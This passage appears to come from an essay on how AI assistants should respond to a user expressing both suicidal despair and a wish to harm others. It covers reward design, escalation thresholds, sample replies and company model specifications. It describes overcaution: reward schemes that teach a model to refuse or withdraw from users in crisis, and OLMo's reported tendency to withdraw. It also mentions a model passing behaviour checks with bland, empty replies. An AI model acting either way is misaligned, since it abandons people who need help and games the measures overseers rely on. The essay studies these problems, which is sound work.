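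Escalation is harder to divide between the two groups, because there can be only one decision. The groups should first decide independently and write down their reasons, then discuss the cases where they disagree. School teams already combine the two kinds of expertise under the Virginia guidelines. If the experts still disagree, the label should include both answers, and the test should accept either.

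The company still has to choose what its assistant does in those cases. That choice weighs a user's privacy against other people's safety, so the company should make it openly and not leave it to whichever raters it hires.

### How rewards can make a model too cautious

During training, a model tries out replies and learns to produce the kind that earn the highest rewards. If the trainers mainly punish harmful replies, refusing can become the safest choice. Suppose a good reply earns 1 point, a harmful one loses 100, and a refusal earns 0. If a fraction q of the model's full replies are harmful, its expected reward for answering is

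(1 − q) − 100q = 1 − 101q

Answering has a positive expected reward only if fewer than about 1% of replies are harmful. A model that would answer well 97% of the time loses about two points per reply on average, so it learns to refuse. But if refusing also loses 5 points, answering scores higher as long as fewer than about 6% of replies are harmful. Trainers therefore have to decide how heavily the reward should penalize abandoning someone in a crisis.

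OLMo's tendency to withdraw could have come from rewards like these, but Judd and colleagues didn't test the cause. Other researchers could look for it in OLMo's training data, which is public.

Rewarding a model for mentioning a crisis line can cause a different kind of over-caution. The model may learn to give the number in reply to every sad message, including one about a breakup or a dead pet. The reward should depend on whether the number suits the conversation, and the model should lose points if it treats a conversation with no sign of despair or violent ideation as an emergency.

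Escalation has a similar problem. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If escalation always prevented the attack, a model that minimised the expected cost would escalate whenever

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 10,000 times F, the model escalates anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking. That threshold may be sensible for a review by a trained person but would be reckless for a police visit, so F, the harm of a false alarm, should be set separately for each step. The threshold should also be higher than this formula gives wherever escalation may not prevent the attack.

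### Why real outcomes are rarely available

Ideally, trainers would reward the model based on what happened to the people involved, but companies rarely find out. A user who stops writing may feel better, be annoyed with the assistant, or have died. An attack may come long after the relevant chat, as in Tumbler Ridge.

Companies learn about only a biased sample of outcomes. Lawsuits and news reports reveal some of the dangers that models missed, but there is no similar record of people who calmed down after a good conversation. Escalation also changes what happens next, so if the police remove a gun and nobody gets hurt, the report may have prevented a killing or been a false alarm. Penalizing the model for every report that wasn't followed by an attack would teach it to ignore real danger.

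There are also too few attackers to learn from. OpenAI makes roughly 200 police referrals a quarter. Even if 1% of them involved someone who would otherwise have attacked, that would be only two examples a quarter, and nobody would know which referrals they were.

Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that companies can't monitor psychological harm directly, because it may build up over many conversations and depends on the person. They propose measuring the AI's replies instead. Using 47,062 synthetic examples, they trained classifiers to detect eight kinds of risky behaviour. The classifiers are useful for monitoring, but a model trained only to avoid a list of bad behaviours could succeed with bland replies that never ask a difficult question.

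Companies can also collect partial feedback, such as whether the user answered the assistant's questions, agreed to call someone, or later said the conversation helped. They should not reward the model for keeping people in the chat as long as possible, because a very long chat can itself be dangerous, as Jonathan Gavalas's may have been.

Partial feedback is most useful for comparing replies that experts already consider acceptable. When users send messages like the sample, a company could randomly vary whether the assistant asks first about suicide or about "them", and measure how often users answer both questions. This would show which order gets people to say more about both dangers, though not which order saves more lives.

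## One conversation worked through, reply by reply

Nobody has published evidence on which question an assistant should ask first, so any answer to the sample message is partly a matter of judgement. The message again is "Nothing matters any more. I'm done, and I'd like some of them to go with me." This would be a reasonable first reply:

> It sounds as if something has got a lot worse lately, and I'd like to understand it. Are you thinking about killing yourself? Who do you mean by "them", and are you thinking about hurting them? If you might act on any of this soon, or you've already hurt yourself, please call emergency services now. In the US or Canada, you can also call or text 988. You can do that and keep talking here.

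The assistant opens by responding to the words "any more" and doesn't claim to know how the writer feels. It also gives a reason for its questions, which would otherwise sound like an interrogation.

The question "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is blunt because a vaguer one is easy to misunderstand. For example, someone who plans to die next week could truthfully answer yes to "Are you safe tonight?" Crisis counsellors also ask directly, and asking doesn't appear to plant the idea.

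The assistant should ask about "them" in the same reply because the writer may never send a second message. Asking who "they" are before asking about harm lets a writer who meant something innocent explain it. A question that starts with "Are you thinking about" is also easier to answer honestly than one that starts with "Are you going to".

The advice to call emergency services is conditional, since most people who write something like this don't need an ambulance. It covers people who have already hurt themselves because they may need one urgently. The 988 number comes after the questions, and the last sentence makes clear that the assistant isn't giving it to end the chat.

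The assistant doesn't refuse anything, because the writer hasn't asked for anything. It also doesn't promise that the chat is private or that the writer isn't in trouble, because either promise could be false.

### Hopeless, with no wish to act

Suppose the writer answers that their employer laid them off that morning. They don't want to die, and by "go with me" they meant that they hoped some of the managers would lose their jobs too. But they can't see the point of looking for work, or of much else.

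> Thanks for explaining. So you'd like them to lose their jobs, but you're not thinking about hurting them or killing yourself. Have I got that right? Do you ever wish you just wouldn't wake up? And is there someone you could tell about today?

Repeating the writer's answer lets them correct it. The question about not waking up checks for passive suicidal ideation, which a person can have while truthfully denying thoughts of killing themselves. Money may be a large part of why the future looks hopeless, so the assistant can then offer practical help, such as working out how long the writer's savings will last or what to say to a partner.

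The assistant has almost nothing to refuse here. If the writer asked for a manager's home address, the assistant should refuse and go back to asking about harm. It doesn't need to urge the writer to get emergency help, though it can say that 988 is also for people who are struggling but not suicidal.

A dangerous person could give the same innocent explanation, so the assistant should keep checking it against what the user says later. If an automated system has flagged the chat, reviewers should dismiss the flag and take no action against the account. They should also correct any safety summary that says the user wanted colleagues to die, because the error could carry over into later chats.

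A teenager needs an adult involved sooner. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users under 18, added in December 2025, that favour early intervention and encourage the user to involve parents or other trusted adults. So if a 15-year-old gave a similar answer about school, the assistant should ask more insistently who they could tell, and offer to help them work out what to say.

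### A wish to die and to hurt others, with no plan

In another version, the writer says they think about suicide most nights. "Them" means two colleagues whose complaint got the writer dismissed. The writer imagines hurting them but hasn't decided anything.

> Thank you for telling me. Before I ask more, I want you to know that this chat isn't confidential the way therapy is. Staff may read it if our systems flag it, and the company can contact the police if it thinks someone is in serious danger. I'm asking because I want you and them to be safe. Have you decided when or how you'd do any of this? Is there a weapon or anything else nearby that you're afraid you might use? Is anyone with you?

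If the answers suggest no immediate danger, the assistant can ask what has stopped the writer so far and help them write a short safety plan, which should cover both dangers. If the worst time is late at night, when the writer rereads the complaint, they could delete their copy, stay away from the office and the colleagues' social media pages, and ring a cousin when the thoughts start. If there is a weapon at home, the cousin could keep it. The assistant can draft the text message to the cousin, since writing it may be the hardest part for someone who feels like a burden.

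The assistant should refuse anything that would help the writer get near the two colleagues, including harmless-looking facts such as their working hours. It should also refuse to write a revenge story about two people like them. Fiction is a known weak point for AI models. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

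The assistant should urge emergency help if the writer can't say that they will be safe tonight, mentions a time, or has started to prepare. It should also do so if the writer is drunk and has a weapon within reach.

That night, reviewers should read the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies. The case needs someone who knows suicide prevention and someone who knows threat assessment. A trained person should contact the writer, and the company can alert a trusted contact after checking that the contact isn't one of the colleagues. The company shouldn't ban the writer for answering honestly.

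Whether to call the police is a close decision. The two colleagues are easy to identify, but there is no plan, and a visit could frighten a suicidal person who has just started to accept help. By default I would not refer the case to the police, but OpenAI's flexible criteria could allow it.

 

Reviewers who decide to wait should write down why and look at the account again the next day.

### A named target, a weapon and a time

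Now suppose the writer names one of the colleagues and says that there is a gun in the car and that it will all be over when her shift ends tonight. These are the elements of the Florida case, plus a clear wish to die.

> This is an emergency. You and she could both die tonight, and it doesn't have to happen. Please don't go there. Move away from the gun, call emergency services, and tell them you're afraid you'll kill her and yourself. Where are you now? Is there someone you trust who could stay on the phone with you?

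The writer has already said enough for the assistant to treat this as urgent, so it shouldn't ask about the grievance or the details of the plan. It tells the writer what to say on the call because a person in this state may not know how to begin. It suggests talking to a friend by phone rather than in person so that nobody else comes near the gun.

The assistant should refuse anything that could help the plan, including directions and a farewell note. If the writer changes the subject, the assistant should return to the emergency call. It mustn't say it has called the police if it hasn't.

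A reviewer needs to see this within minutes. OpenAI aims to review possible trusted-contact alerts in under an hour, which would be too slow if the shift ends in 40 minutes. The reviewer should call the police where the colleague works, give them the writer's exact words, and ask them to warn her. The reviewer should also mention the wish to die, so that the police can send someone with crisis training if they have anyone. The company should leave the account open until officers reach the writer, because the chat may be the only contact anyone has with the writer. If the writer says it was a joke, the reviewer should tell the police but not ask them to stop.

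### What the companies tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had separate rules for suicide and violence (OpenAI, 2025). The model was to respond supportively to signs of suicide risk, even indirect ones, and to advise immediate help if the danger was imminent. If a user showed an intention to do something illegal, the model was to refuse help it might have given someone else. That rule fits the refusal to look up a colleague's working hours, although a user who only imagines hurting people hasn't quite stated an intention.

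The sample replies in that version are less useful for the combined case. The recommended answer to "I want to shoot someone" suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional, and the rules treat a bare refusal as a lesser fault. The recommended answer to a user who might kill themselves is sympathetic and gives crisis numbers. Neither answer asks about the other danger, and none of the examples under these rules shows a person who may be a danger to both themselves and others.

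Two details in the 2025 text could even discourage good questions. The text told the model never to decide whether to refuse by asking about a user's intent. The questions in the worked replies are meant to find out who is in danger, but a model could easily learn to avoid both kinds. The text also condemned a reply that asked whether the user already had a gun or wanted advice on getting one. That reply is terrible because it offers the advice, but a counsellor would also ask about the gun, in order to get it out of reach.

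OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since then, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the reorganised version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The sample message would make a better example because a reply to it can be warm and still be bad.

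Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its equivalent document, relies more on general principles. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire, because Claude might come to care more about following procedure than about helping. This supports the reply to the laid-off worker, who needed someone to listen and perhaps help with a budget. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also tells Claude to point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, which fits the case with the gun. But with principles this broad, a lot depends on training, including whether Claude asks about "them" at all.

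### Staying in the conversation or handing over

The argument for handing over quickly to a counsellor is that they can do things a chatbot can't, such as hear slurred speech, call back in an hour or send an ambulance. Every further reply from a model is also another chance to get something wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, which still allows for some failures when the stakes are very high.

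Giving the user a phone number connects them with human help only if they call it. They chose to type to a machine, perhaps because they couldn't face speaking to a person. If the assistant withdraws after giving the number, they may end up talking to nobody.

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep supporting the user while pointing them to human help. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts mentions 988, then says "Let's keep talking." A crisis-support document from Anthropic says that Claude should stay supportive while encouraging people to connect with human help. When a classifier on the Claude website detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with ways to reach a person. Anthropic gets these contacts from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. While the banner is on screen, Claude doesn't have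 to repeat the number in every reply.

The assistant should stay until the writer has reached someone. It can offer to wait while they call, or help them write the first sentence of a text to a crisis line. Once they are talking to a counsellor, it should step back, because it would distract them. In the emergency with the gun, its only aim should be to get the writer to make that call.

Staying in the conversation is harder to defend when it involves violence as well as despair. The 2025 Model Spec told the model never to quit a mental health conversation, but ChatGPT can now end chats that seem fixated on violence. If the writer keeps returning to the colleagues, the assistant can say that it won't discuss what they deserve again, and ask how the writer will get through the night.

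### Whether to discuss nihilism

The writer may object that "nothing matters" is a conclusion, not a mood, and challenge the assistant to refute it. One view is that the assistant should take the challenge seriously. Some respected philosophers defend nihilism, and a writer who has read them will notice an evasion and may conclude that nobody is willing to listen. Cheerful reassurance is no better, and the 2025 Model Spec ruled out telling a suicidal user that life holds many great things. An honest discussion could also help. Using David Benatar's distinction between cosmic and personal meaning, the assistant can grant that life has no cosmic meaning and still point out that the writer's sister cares about them.

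The opposing view is that the debate distracts from a possible emergency. A language model can produce endless fluent arguments for nihilism, and one that tends to agree with its users may strengthen the writer's despair. People also rarely become hopeless because of an argument, so winning one may not help them.

An assistant shouldn't respond to the violent half of the message by arguing that, if nothing matters, what the colleagues did doesn't matter and revenge wouldn't either. The logic is sound, but someone who is already angry about a grievance will probably hear that their injury is unimportant.

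Nobody appears to have tested how such discussions affect people in despair. Until someone does, the assistant should ask about safety first and keep any philosophy short and close to the writer's own life:

> Some philosophers do think that, and I can't settle it tonight. But you said "any more". What used to matter to you?

A convinced nihilist can reject the question and keep arguing, which is harmless if they are safe. A hopeless person may mention a daughter, or a band they used to play in, and the assistant can ask about that. If the person uses nihilism to argue that killing people is acceptable, the assistant should disagree plainly and return to the danger.

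### Telling users that someone may read their answers

The assistant asks about a gun to help keep people safe, but the answer could also end up in an arrest report. This is the best argument for a warning, because a person should know who may read an answer before giving it. Many therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment for this reason. ChatGPT already tells users before OpenAI alerts their trusted contact.

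The argument against a warning is that it could stop both suicidal users and would-be attackers from talking, as news of an arrest might, and that far more people would see it than the company ever reports. The assistant also can't make the warning precise, because it usually doesn't know whether anyone will read the chat.

A warning about the police can do less harm if it comes later. The worked replies don't mention the police before asking about suicide, so the laid-off worker never sees a warning. The writer with violent thoughts gets one just before the questions about plans and weapons, whose answers are the most likely to become evidence. Some people will stop there, but by then they will have said that they are suicidal and been given a number to call.

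The assistant doesn't warn the writer with the gun that staff may read the chat and may call the police. This is harder to justify, especially because the assistant asks where the writer is. But the writer has already disclosed the plan, and announcing a police call might make them act sooner. With two lives at risk, the assistant can avoid the subject unless the writer raises it. If the writer asks whether anyone will see the chat, the assistant should answer truthfully.

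That exception is fair only if everyone has been clearly notified beforehand. A company could show a notice of two or three sentences, separate from the terms of service, when a person first uses the assistant. The notice could add that reviewers have limited access and a duty of confidentiality, as OpenAI says its own do. The assistant should also avoid reassurance the company may not be able to honour. In OpenAI's example about the aircraft, ChatGPT tells the user "You're not in trouble." That is kind and probably true for someone only frightened, but the writer of the sample message could be in trouble by the next morning.

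A company can measure how often the warning deters users from answering by showing it to a random half of those who reach that point and comparing how many in each half answer. If many suicidal users stop replying after reading it, the company should try gentler wording or rely on the earlier notice.
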